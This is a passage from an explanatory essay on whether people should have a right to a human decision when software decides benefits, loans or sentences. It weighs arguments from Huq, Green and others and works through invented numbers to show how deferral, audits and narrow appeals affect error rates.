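Giving people a hearing need not add many errors. In the invented appeals example earlier, reviewers heard 440 people and the total number of errors rose by 12, about one for every 37 people heard. Many offices might accept that, and they could limit the increase by letting reviewers correct facts, such as the faulty background check on Catherine Taylor, but not replace the software's prediction with their own. An appeal is a better way to give people a hearing than an opt-out, because a person who opts out gives up the software's accuracy before knowing whether they have anything to object to.

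### Reasons from someone who can answer for them

A government that stops someone's benefit should be able to explain why. Giving reasons shows respect for the person, lets them reply, and discourages officials from acting on a hunch.

Huq points out that governments often act without giving reasons. Police can stop people in the street, the US Supreme Court can refuse to hear cases, and legislatures can change people's rights without explaining why. He also argues that software has reasons behind it, which people supplied when they chose its data and goals, and that these may be harder to manipulate afterwards than a judge's reasons.

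This is true of the Finnish lender's software, since somebody had decided that sex and mother tongue should count. But the rejected applicant needed someone to defend that decision to him, and he had to go to a tribunal to get anything like it. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and Van Domselaar, 2025) likewise bases the right to an explanation of AI used in court on the value of being able to contest a decision.

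The need for someone to explain a decision does not justify extra errors, because an organisation can have a person explain the decision without letting them change it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act already works this way. The person explaining needs some influence over the system, though, because a call-centre worker who reads out a list of factors cannot answer for them. Letting people opt out of automated decisions would not help much, because the official who took over the case might not explain it any better.

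### Someone who could stand in your place

The law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be vulnerable to the same kind of judgment themselves, an ideal they call *role-reversibility*. A human judge could one day be a defendant and go to prison, but an AI judge could not. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), they treat this ideal as a matter of duty, which would be a reason to keep some judgments human even if machines became better by every practical measure.

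Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because of what it achieves, and that AI judges might achieve the same things without it. For example, role-reversibility may discourage judges from imposing burdens they would not accept themselves, but a machine with no interests might not need that discouragement. The people who write its rules do have interests, but that is a reason to make them answerable rather than to put a human in every case.

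Role-reversibility is also a weak protection in practice. The Dutch judges who upheld the ruinous childcare benefit debts could in principle have been parents facing the same debts.

If role-reversibility is an absolute duty, no number of errors can outweigh it. That is hard to accept at the benefits office, where 50 families would lose their money so that a fellow citizen could decide their claims. An absolute duty is more plausible for criminal punishment, where the state condemns a person. Even there, a defendant who knew that the software convicted fewer innocent people might prefer it. But if role-reversibility is something a democracy needs, individual defendants cannot waive it, and the law would have to require human judges for everyone.

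### Mercy and exceptions to rules

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that role-reversibility makes mercy possible. They consider mercy essential to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. Re and Solow-Niederman predict that AI judging will move the law from "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, towards "codified justice", which relies on standard rules.

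Huq thinks mercy is a poor basis for a right because it is a favour nobody is entitled to. It has become rare even in criminal justice, and he sees no reason why its revival should start with algorithmic decisions.

But a person with no right to mercy can still object to a procedure that rules it out. Legislators may also write a strict rule expecting officials to make exceptions. If software then applies the rule to everybody, the law becomes harsher without anyone voting for the change. Huq accepts that human discretion can keep a law's aims open to revision, but he thinks other institutions could do this.

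Mercy can justify many departures from the software's answer, but not errors of fact. If the law permits leniency towards the young, the lighter sentences that Virginia judges gave young defendants were not mistakes, though they may have led to more crime.

Allowing exceptions can also introduce bias, as lenient exceptions for white defendants did in Kentucky and Virginia. An organisation that allows exceptions should record the reason for each one and compare how often different groups get them.

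An appeal is a better way to provide mercy than an opt-out, because only people who face a burden need mercy, and they usually know why they need it once they receive the decision. The reviewer must also have the legal power to make exceptions, which the Dutch judges did not think they had.

### Dignity and individual treatment

Advocates of human decisions often say that an algorithm treats a person as a set of data points. Their concern draws on the idea that the state must not use people as mere objects. Germany's Constitutional Court relied on that idea in 2006 when it struck down a law that let the military shoot down a hijacked plane.

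Huq argues that "dignity" is too vague to settle much, since a 2011 survey found US Supreme Court justices using the word in five different senses. He also thinks that human decisions can be more humiliating than automated ones, because a claimant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a few minutes and may simply dislike her. He mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot that people found easier to talk to because they did not feel judged.

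Another version of the argument is that decisions should rest on a person's own conduct, not on statistics about similar people. Huq answers that software can use individual evidence and that people also generalise. But he finds one situation where the difference between individual and statistical evidence matters. For example, if a laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time, a friend who sees it and an owner who only knows the odds may both correctly believe it is blue, but only the friend would have noticed if it had been another colour.

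In the same way, a fraud finding based only on the odds would be the same whether or not the claimant had cheated. Such a finding cannot deter fraud, because being honest does not protect anyone from it. Huq replies that deterrence is the state's interest, not the individual's, and that governments mostly use machine learning for predictions. His first reply is unconvincing, because an honest person has an interest in not being punished as a cheat. But the remedy is to require evidence about the person before accusing them. Software can take evidence like payslips into account, and a human official can ignore it.

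People disagree about whether it is more degrading to be judged by a human or a machine, so an opt-out serves dignity better than an appeal. A qualified claimant at the benefits office could choose a human and accept a 10% risk of wrongful refusal instead of 5%. The added risk is large, but she would bear it herself. The office would have a better case for refusing her an opt-out if officials also approved many more unqualified claims, since those mistakes would affect other people.

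### Someone to hold responsible

Shany (2025) observes in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* that when many companies contribute to a system and it behaves unpredictably, victims may struggle to identify a human responsible for the harm. That could erode their right to an effective remedy. Putting a named person in charge of each decision seems to solve this problem.

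But having a human decide can also hide who is responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the people inside, but the person who takes the blame protects the technology and the company behind it. If the allegations against Cigna are true, patients could blame its medical directors for refusals that the doctors had no time to investigate.

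Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Edmond Awad and others in which people blamed drivers more than automated cars when both made mistakes. People could therefore direct their anger at a token reviewer instead of the managers who can fix the system.

The need to hold someone responsible does not justify tolerating any extra error from human decisions, because the company behind the software can accept responsibility, as the manufacturer of IDx-DR does, or the law can impose it. A person harmed by such a system needs a solvent company to sue and a court or regulator that will hear the case, and neither an opt-out nor an appeal to the company's own staff provides these.

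### What people want from a decision-maker

Lobel thinks laws requiring human review reinforce an irrational fear of machines. Psychologists use the term *algorithm aversion* for a preference for humans over software that performs as well or better. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) add that researchers also use the term when nobody knows which performs better, or even when humans perform better. Calling the preference a mistake makes sense only in some of these cases.

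Sunstein and Gaffe review the causes of algorithm aversion and distinguish preferences based on bias or missing information from those based on good reasons, such as caring about something besides accuracy. The table's last column applies that distinction to decisions officials or companies make about people.

| Why people prefer a human | Example | Mistake or value? |
|---|---|---|
| They want to make their own choices | Planning a holiday without an app | A value, but one that an official's decision does not satisfy |
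| They think some decisions are morally for humans | Bail, asylum, sentencing | A value if it survives good information about accuracy |
| They trust an expert's special knowledge | A doctor's diagnosis | A mistake if the software has outperformed such experts |
| They do not know why software works | Software that predicts which jokes a person will like | Usually a mistake |
| They forgive people's errors more easily | Abandoning a program after one bad answer | A mistake |
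| They think the software leaves something out | Technicians who foresee side effects of its advice | Sometimes correct |

The joke software did better than people's own friends and relatives, and people trusted it more once they understood how it worked. Moral objections may be harder to change. Sunstein and Gaffe cite research by Sunstein and Lucia Reisch in which many people clearly preferred either humans or algorithms, and brief information favouring the other side did not change their preference. The preference may have reflected their values, or a few sentences may not have been enough to persuade them.

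Whether people prefer a human or an algorithm depends on the task. In a 2019 study, participants preferred human advice on romantic partners, news articles and songs, and algorithmic advice on driving directions, data analysis and the weather. They trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed more subjective. Other studies have found that people favour automated decisions in some public settings, including traffic control and university admissions. According to the National Center for State Courts (2023), people inside and outside the legal professions accept AI more readily when it helps a judge gather initial information. People are also less averse to algorithms when they think human officials are corrupt.

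These answers may overstate how many people would ask for a human. Sunstein and Gaffe report emerging evidence that people use algorithmic advice more consistently when they make real judgments than when they answer hypothetical questions. Most of the research also comes from Western countries, and the 2019 study was done before ChatGPT was released.

Chen and colleagues tested whether better procedure could make AI judges seem as fair as human ones. In two experiments, Americans read descriptions of a consumer dispute, a bail decision or a sentencing. The researchers varied whether the judge was human or an algorithm, whether there was a hearing, and whether the decision was easy to understand.

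Participants rated human judges as fairer than AI judges. A hearing raised the ratings of both, so AI judges could close the gap by offering something human judges did not, such as a hearing or a clearer decision. An exploratory analysis suggested that the gap came mainly from beliefs that human judges were more accurate and thorough, and less from doubts about whether the AI judge gave people a voice or understood their position.

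Much of the preference for human judges may therefore depend on a belief about performance, which evidence could change. But the participants rated descriptions of cases, and someone who has just lost a home might judge the procedure differently. Ratings of fairness are also easy to exploit, since a lender could make its decisions seem fairer by adding a hearing that never changes them.

### A right to a human or a right to a better decision

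Huq also considers benefits to society as a whole. Requiring a human decision can slow the state down, which might be desirable for decisions about launching drone strikes. It might also limit the power that governments and large companies gain from holding everyone's data. Human judges also develop the law as they decide new cases. Huq takes these points seriously but thinks an individual right is a poor way to secure these benefits, because it depends on scattered people choosing to use it. He thinks regular audits and direct measures against concentrated power would work better.

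He concludes that no reason supports a general right to a human decision, since each one either covers only some decisions or could be served in another way. He suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead, made by software that uses sound data and meets professional and constitutional standards. His argument is persuasive against a right that covers every automated decision, but weaker against a right to ask for an exception or to correct a false record, particularly where nobody audits the software.

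In *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, the political theorist Ziyaad Bhorat argues that people become good moral and political decision-makers through practice, so automating moral decisions would weaken their ability to make them. This may be a good reason to keep juries and elected councils, but it is a poor reason to have a clerk review a loan, because hardly anyone but the clerk would get any practice.

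The right has spread without agreement on its justification. Shany argued in 2023 that it was becoming an international human right, which would apply to everyone and oblige states to protect people from companies as well as officials. Besides European, American and Chinese laws, he cited an African Union convention that took effect that June with 15 participating states. The number of laws shows that the right is popular, but it doesn't show that Huq's objections are wrong. Some governments have since retreated from it, including those of California and the United Kingdom.

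In his 2025 paper, Shany notes that human rights could also support a claim to AI. For example, a patient might invoke the right to the highest attainable standard of health to demand a diagnosis from software that outperforms doctors.

The law professor Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, develops Huq's conclusion into a right to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. He thinks many people would welcome automated government, especially if the alternative is a cursory human decision or a wait of several years. He cites eBay's automated system for disputes between buyers and sellers, whose users were more likely to return to eBay than customers who had never had a dispute. But eBay's customers can shop elsewhere, while a benefit claimant usually has only one office to deal with.

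A right to a better decision would also be hard for one person to use. A claimant can ask for a human without knowing anything about error rates. But to show that a human would have decided better or worse, she would need the results of many other people's cases, which the agency holds and may never have checked.

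## Ways of designing human review that lower error

Agencies often fail to check their own decisions, and the scholar Ben Green proposes that the law make them do so before they rely on a human reviewer. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for a human check on government software. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

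The last seven require the most from reviewers, who must be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works, and weigh all other relevant information. Green thinks none of this reliably improves decisions. Judges already have the power to disagree and often use it badly, explanations can make people trust wrong advice, and automation bias persists even when people are told to verify the output. He also argues that agencies buy software because it predicts better than their staff, but then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than making the predictions themselves.

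Green also argues that requiring a human can make poor software look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that must not change any. In Detroit, police arrested a man after a false face-recognition match. The software companies and the police chief blamed the officers involved, although the chief has said the system is wrong 96% of the time.

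Green wants a government agency that uses software for a decision to justify the software in a written report. The report should consider how much the decision depends on individual discretion and how trustworthy the software is for that task. He does not want governments to let software decide alone.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy software | Mainly or only people, with software where research shows that it helps | People alone |
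| Trustworthy software | Mainly or only software | Mainly or only people, with software where research shows that it helps |

Before people and software could share the work, the agency would have to test the arrangement with lay people and then with practitioners. It could go ahead only if the software improved decisions and reviewers could do what the agency asked of them. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar process for surveillance technology since 2018, in which city departments must publish a report and get the council's consent.

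The tests take time, and an agency may keep using a worse process while they run. Green's advice to change or stop using software that ignores an important fact is also too strict, because nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter, like the German husband's severance payment. A lender whose software works for nearly everybody would do better to keep it and find a way to catch the exceptions.

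### Sending only some cases to a person

One way to lower error is *deferral*, in which software decides most cases and passes the rest to a human. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, using photographs that doctors had already graded for diabetic eye disease. Doctors made errors in about 5.5% of cases and the software in about 4%. Dividing the photographs between them reduced errors to about 3.5%. The software made no errors on about 40% of the photographs and many on a small group. Leaving the easy photographs to the software gave doctors enough time for several of them to look at each hard one.

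The simplest way to divide cases between software and humans is by confidence. The software gives each answer a score, and a human reviews every case that scores below a threshold. But a score of 0.99 does not necessarily mean the answer has a 99% chance of being right. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable set-ups. The set-ups were between 68.2% and 70.3% accurate, measured against human coders. But a threshold of 0.99 would have sent 0.9% of the answers to a human under one set-up and 41% under another.

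Sending a human only the questions on which the eight set-ups disagreed would not have solved the problem, because on 191 of the about 900 questions where all eight agreed, their answer differed from the human coders'. Yorke also read 37 British and EU policy documents and found that they leave important choices about thresholds to the organisations.

A safer way to set a threshold is to have experts check a random sample of the answers that would go out without review. Suppose an office will tolerate errors in at most 5% of those answers. If the true rate were 5%, the chance that 59 randomly chosen answers were all correct would be 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times, or just under 5%. So if the experts check 59 answers and find no errors, the office can be about 95% confident that the rate is below its limit. With one error, it needs a sample of 93 for the same confidence. An office that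 tries many thresholds on the same sample and keeps the one with the best results needs a stricter test, because that threshold may have done well by chance.

*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) presents a method of this kind for AI systems that check and revise their own answers. From the settings that pass a statistical test based on experts' judgements, it chooses the one that automates the most tasks. Simpler rules, which released an answer after consistently high scores, either exceeded the 5% limit or automated at most 1.3% of tasks. The method requires experts' time before launch, and probably again whenever the mix of cases changes.

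### Learning when the human is better

A confidence threshold takes no account of how good the human is. *Learning to defer* does, and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, describe a way to do it:

1. Collect past cases with the correct answer and the decision a human expert made.
2. Train two functions together, one to answer and one (the "rejector") to choose who answers. A mistake counts against the pair whether the software or the expert made it.
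3. In a new case, let the software answer if its best answer is more likely to be right than the expert's. Otherwise, pass the case to the expert.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applications, with these invented numbers of errors:

| Applicants | Number | Errors if software decides | Errors if staff decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady salary | 700 | 14 | 42 |
| Self-employed | 200 | 30 | 40 |
| Income about to change | 100 | 30 | 10 |
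| All | 1,000 | 74 | 92 |

The software's confidence is lowest for the last two groups. A confidence threshold that sent both to staff would produce 14 + 40 + 10 = 64 errors. Learning to defer would send staff only the third group, producing 14 + 30 + 10 = 54 errors and leaving staff a third as many files to read. Staff do better on that group because they can ask about a new job or a pension. The rejector doesn't need data on what they ask, only evidence that they tend to be right about such applicants. The software might also improve on the self-employed, because it would no longer have to fit the third group too.

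The method needs past cases with known answers, which lenders don't have for people they refused. It also assumes that experts remain equally accurate when they see only the deferred cases, and they may not. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that systems set to defer about 10% of chest X-rays deferred between 38% and 48% of those in the rarer category. They also asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not. People classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were smooth. The researchers suspect that people expected a more even mix and changed their answers to fit. They suggest warning reviewers that the mix may be lopsided.

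Reviewers can also become overloaded. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats deferral as a queue, in which each case takes up review time and waiting time. The software gets feedback only on cases that a human has reviewed. If it is confident and wrong about some type of applicant, the error may therefore go undetected unless the office also sends reviewers a few randomly chosen cases that the software was confident about.

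Deferral is already common in practice. Mozannar and Sontag cite Facebook, where software filters posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators screen the rest. The yellow light in German banks works in a similar way, as does the Spanish breast-screening programme in which software cleared low-risk scans. In the EU, though, any case the software decides alone is a solely automated decision. If it significantly affects the person, the organisation needs one of the exceptions in Article 22.

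### Making the reviewer add something

An organisation can ask human reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the software's. The reviewers then have to look at the evidence, and the software's answer cannot influence their first impression. Green cites experiments in which this improved decisions. But in the trial of an AI system built to work with doctors, those who gave their own assessment first did no better than those who saw the AI's assessment first.

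Recording the human's and the system's separate answers lets the office investigate a sample of the disagreements and learn which answer was right. Independent double reading in breast screening uses the same design with two people. The design is expensive because a human has to judge every case in full, so it suits serious decisions or a sample of ordinary ones.

An office can spend less by letting reviewers change a decision only when the person supplies new information or shows that a fact on file is wrong. In the invented appeals example, reviewers who could reconsider everything corrected 60 wrongful refusals but made 72 wrongful grants, which added 12 errors overall. Suppose instead that 48 of the 80 wrongly refused appellants can produce a relevant new fact, and all 48 win. Of the 360 rightly refused, 36 produce something new, and 18 of those persuade the reviewer. The narrower review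 then reduces total errors by 30. But 12 wrongly refused people who would have won under the broader appeal now lose, because the software had the right facts about them but weighed those facts badly.

The evidence for this rule is indirect. The radiologists who read chest X-rays and the better bail judges both benefited from information the software lacked. But the weaker judges relied on irrelevant facts, so an office would have to tell its reviewers which new facts count. Some successful appeals against American health insurers already work this way, when somebody sends a document that was missing from the original request.

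Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020), in *Contestable Black Boxes*, propose an even narrower appeal, which would only check whether the software followed rules the organisation had written in advance. Their example is Lufthansa, whose pricing software raised fares by up to 30% after a competitor went bankrupt. The German competition authority cleared the company, which showed that its cheaper seats had sold out and that prices within each tier were comparable to previous years'. Both conditions could be written as rules that a computer can check. If Australia's benefits department had written such a rule requiring payments to depend on fortnightly earnings, any Robodebt decision that used averaged income would have failed the check.

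Such a check requires the organisation to keep the inputs, a log of events and the exact version of the software for every decision, and keeping these records may conflict with data protection. It also works only where the rules are clear. It could show that a lender's software used an applicant's sex, but not that the applicant would have repaid.

### Auditing the decisions and the reviewers

Appeals correct the cases that people complain about. In a random audit, examiners re-decide a sample of all cases, including approvals and refusals that nobody challenged, and look for the causes of any errors. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 wrong. An audit of 1,000 should find about 20 errors. If ten of them come from the same faulty background check, repairing it and reopening every case that relied on it would correct about 100 decisions.

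The examiners have to be more accurate than the software, or there has to be more than one of them. If the software is wrong 2% of the time and a single examiner is wrong 5% of the time, they will disagree in about 68 of the 1,000 cases, and the examiner will be wrong in 49 of those. The measured error rate for the software would then be nearly 7%. A second examiner independently reviewing the 68 disputed files would remove most of that overestimate for little extra work.

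Michigan's review of its fraud findings was an audit of this kind, but it came too late. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), an American legal blog, cites research on mass errors at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on veterans' benefits. The researchers argue that accuracy there depends on a mix of outside intervention, oversight by the people affected and internal management. Outside intervention matters because an agency that benefits from its errors may ignore its own audit, much as Australia's agency ignored its tribunal. Audits also don't help someone outside the sample whose case went wrong for an unusual reason.

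An office can test its reviewers by hiding cases with known answers among their ordinary work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI that writes and tests software, recommends tracking how many planted faults reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers get 100 cases in which the software's answer is wrong and 100 in which it is right, and they reverse 40 of the wrong answers and 5 of the right ones. If an audit shows that the software is wrong 12% of the time, review corrects 4.8 errors per 100 decisions and adds 4.4. If the software improves and is wrong only 10% of the time, the same reviewers correct 4 and add 4.5. The office therefore needs both the test and the audit. It also needs a larger test than this one, because 5 reversals out of 100 give only a rough estimate of how often reviewers reverse right answers.

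Simpler measures, such as how often a reviewer overrides the machine, are less reliable. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* holds that a person who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing, but this is too strong over short periods, because a careful reviewer of accurate software may go a month without meeting an error. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight either, and recommends also reading individual cases. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on oversight is conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial tasks, so there is little evidence of how any of these measures perform in a working office.

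### Taking away the power to override

A reviewer whose reversals are wrong more often than right adds errors, and the office could stop letting them reverse decisions. But these reviewers are hard to identify. Suppose an office has 50 reviewers, all of whom are right in 60% of their reversals, and it checks 20 reversals by each. By chance alone, about three of them will have been right in 8 or fewer, and the office would remove three good reviewers. The bail researchers had the same difficulty with judges who had decided hundreds of cases each. When a reviewer has changed a yes into a no, selective labels make the reversal even harder to check.

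Reviewers who fear losing the power to override may also stop using it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that overriding should not harm the careers of staff who have throughput targets, and that training should include cases in which the machine is known to be wrong. UnitedHealth's subsidiary did the opposite, according to its internal documents.

An office can more easily restrict types of reversal than individual people, because it can pool everybody's results. The companies in the hiring study, for example, could have forbidden recruiters to hire red applicants over better-rated ones but still let them choose yellow applicants over green ones, where the evidence of harm was weak. Allegheny County has a milder restriction, which requires a supervisor to approve some overrides. This takes supervisors' time and may also discourage some good overrides.

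### The right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Green's proposal puts duties on agencies. Huq would give people a matching right to software that uses sound data and meets its industry's standards. In Psyche, he says a review of the software should check whether its design produces a high error rate, how its errors are distributed, including whether vulnerable groups bear more of them, and whether the designer can justify the design given the best technology available.

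Huq wants a mandatory audit or an ombudsman to enforce this right, because individual complaints give a partial and distorted picture. In 2020 he described it as a right that courts could enforce. *Constitutional Rights in the Machine-Learning State*, his follow-up article, says that individual lawsuits are poorly suited to addressing errors in a system's design, and recommends combining regulation in advance with lawsuits on behalf of many people.

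He leaves the details open, but claimants accused by Michigan's fraud system, for example, might sue together. The court would ask the agency or an independent auditor what share of accusations were false and how that share differed between groups, rather than decide which claimants had cheated. It could then order the agency to repair or withdraw the system and reopen its findings.

The court would also have to choose a benchmark for judging the software. About 44% of the fraud findings that staff made with Michigan's system were false, roughly half the rate of the system alone. Software with 40% false findings would do better than the staff but would still be far too inaccurate. Huq therefore asks whether any affordable system could catch fraud without accusing so many innocent people.

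"Well-calibrated" has a narrower meaning in statistics, where it describes predictions that match observed rates. For example, 10% of the people given a 10% risk of default do default. This would be a poor legal test on its own, because a lender that gave every applicant a 10% risk would pass if a tenth of them defaulted, although its scores would not distinguish between applicants. The same score can also correspond to the same risk in two groups, as in the first section's example, and still lead to very unequal rates of wrongful refusal. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) adds that the calibration measures most useful to decision-makers are often impractical to estimate from data. A court would therefore also need error rates and a decision about which errors matter most.

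Existing American law would not easily support such a case. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* finds that administrative law is poorly suited to reviewing agencies' software, before or after they adopt it. The closest rules may be California's exceptions for hiring and pay software, but those exceptions do not set an error rate.

### What each right does for a person the software gets wrong

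| Why the decision was wrong | Right to human review | Right to a well-calibrated decision |
|---|---|---|
| A false fact on file, as with Catherine Taylor | Good chance of correction if she knows to ask | Nothing, unless an audit finds many such facts |
| A fact the software never had, such as a severance payment | Good chance of correction | Nothing, if the software performs well overall |
| A bad rule applied to everyone, as in Robodebt | Corrects one case at a time, if the reviewer may depart from the rule | Repair for everyone, including people who never complained |
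| A reasonable prediction that turned out wrong | The reviewer can only make another prediction | Nothing |

The last row covers many of the errors that good software makes. In Yorke's experiment, set-ups that were almost equally accurate gave different labels to 24.3% of the questions. Two lenders could use equally good programs and reach opposite decisions about the same applicant. Huq's right would give her no claim against the lender that refused her, and a human reviewer would have no particular reason to know which program was correct.

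Huq's right is weakest in the second row, because the person has useful information that nobody is required to consider. Human reviewers may also notice a change before an audit does. *calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024) makes this point about medicine, where developers often test a model before doctors start using it but rarely afterwards, so a doctor may be the first to see that its assumptions no longer hold. An appeal limited to new information would cover the first two rows with a modest increase in errors, and an agency could offer it alongside regular audits, though it would do little for people who never learn that software refused them.
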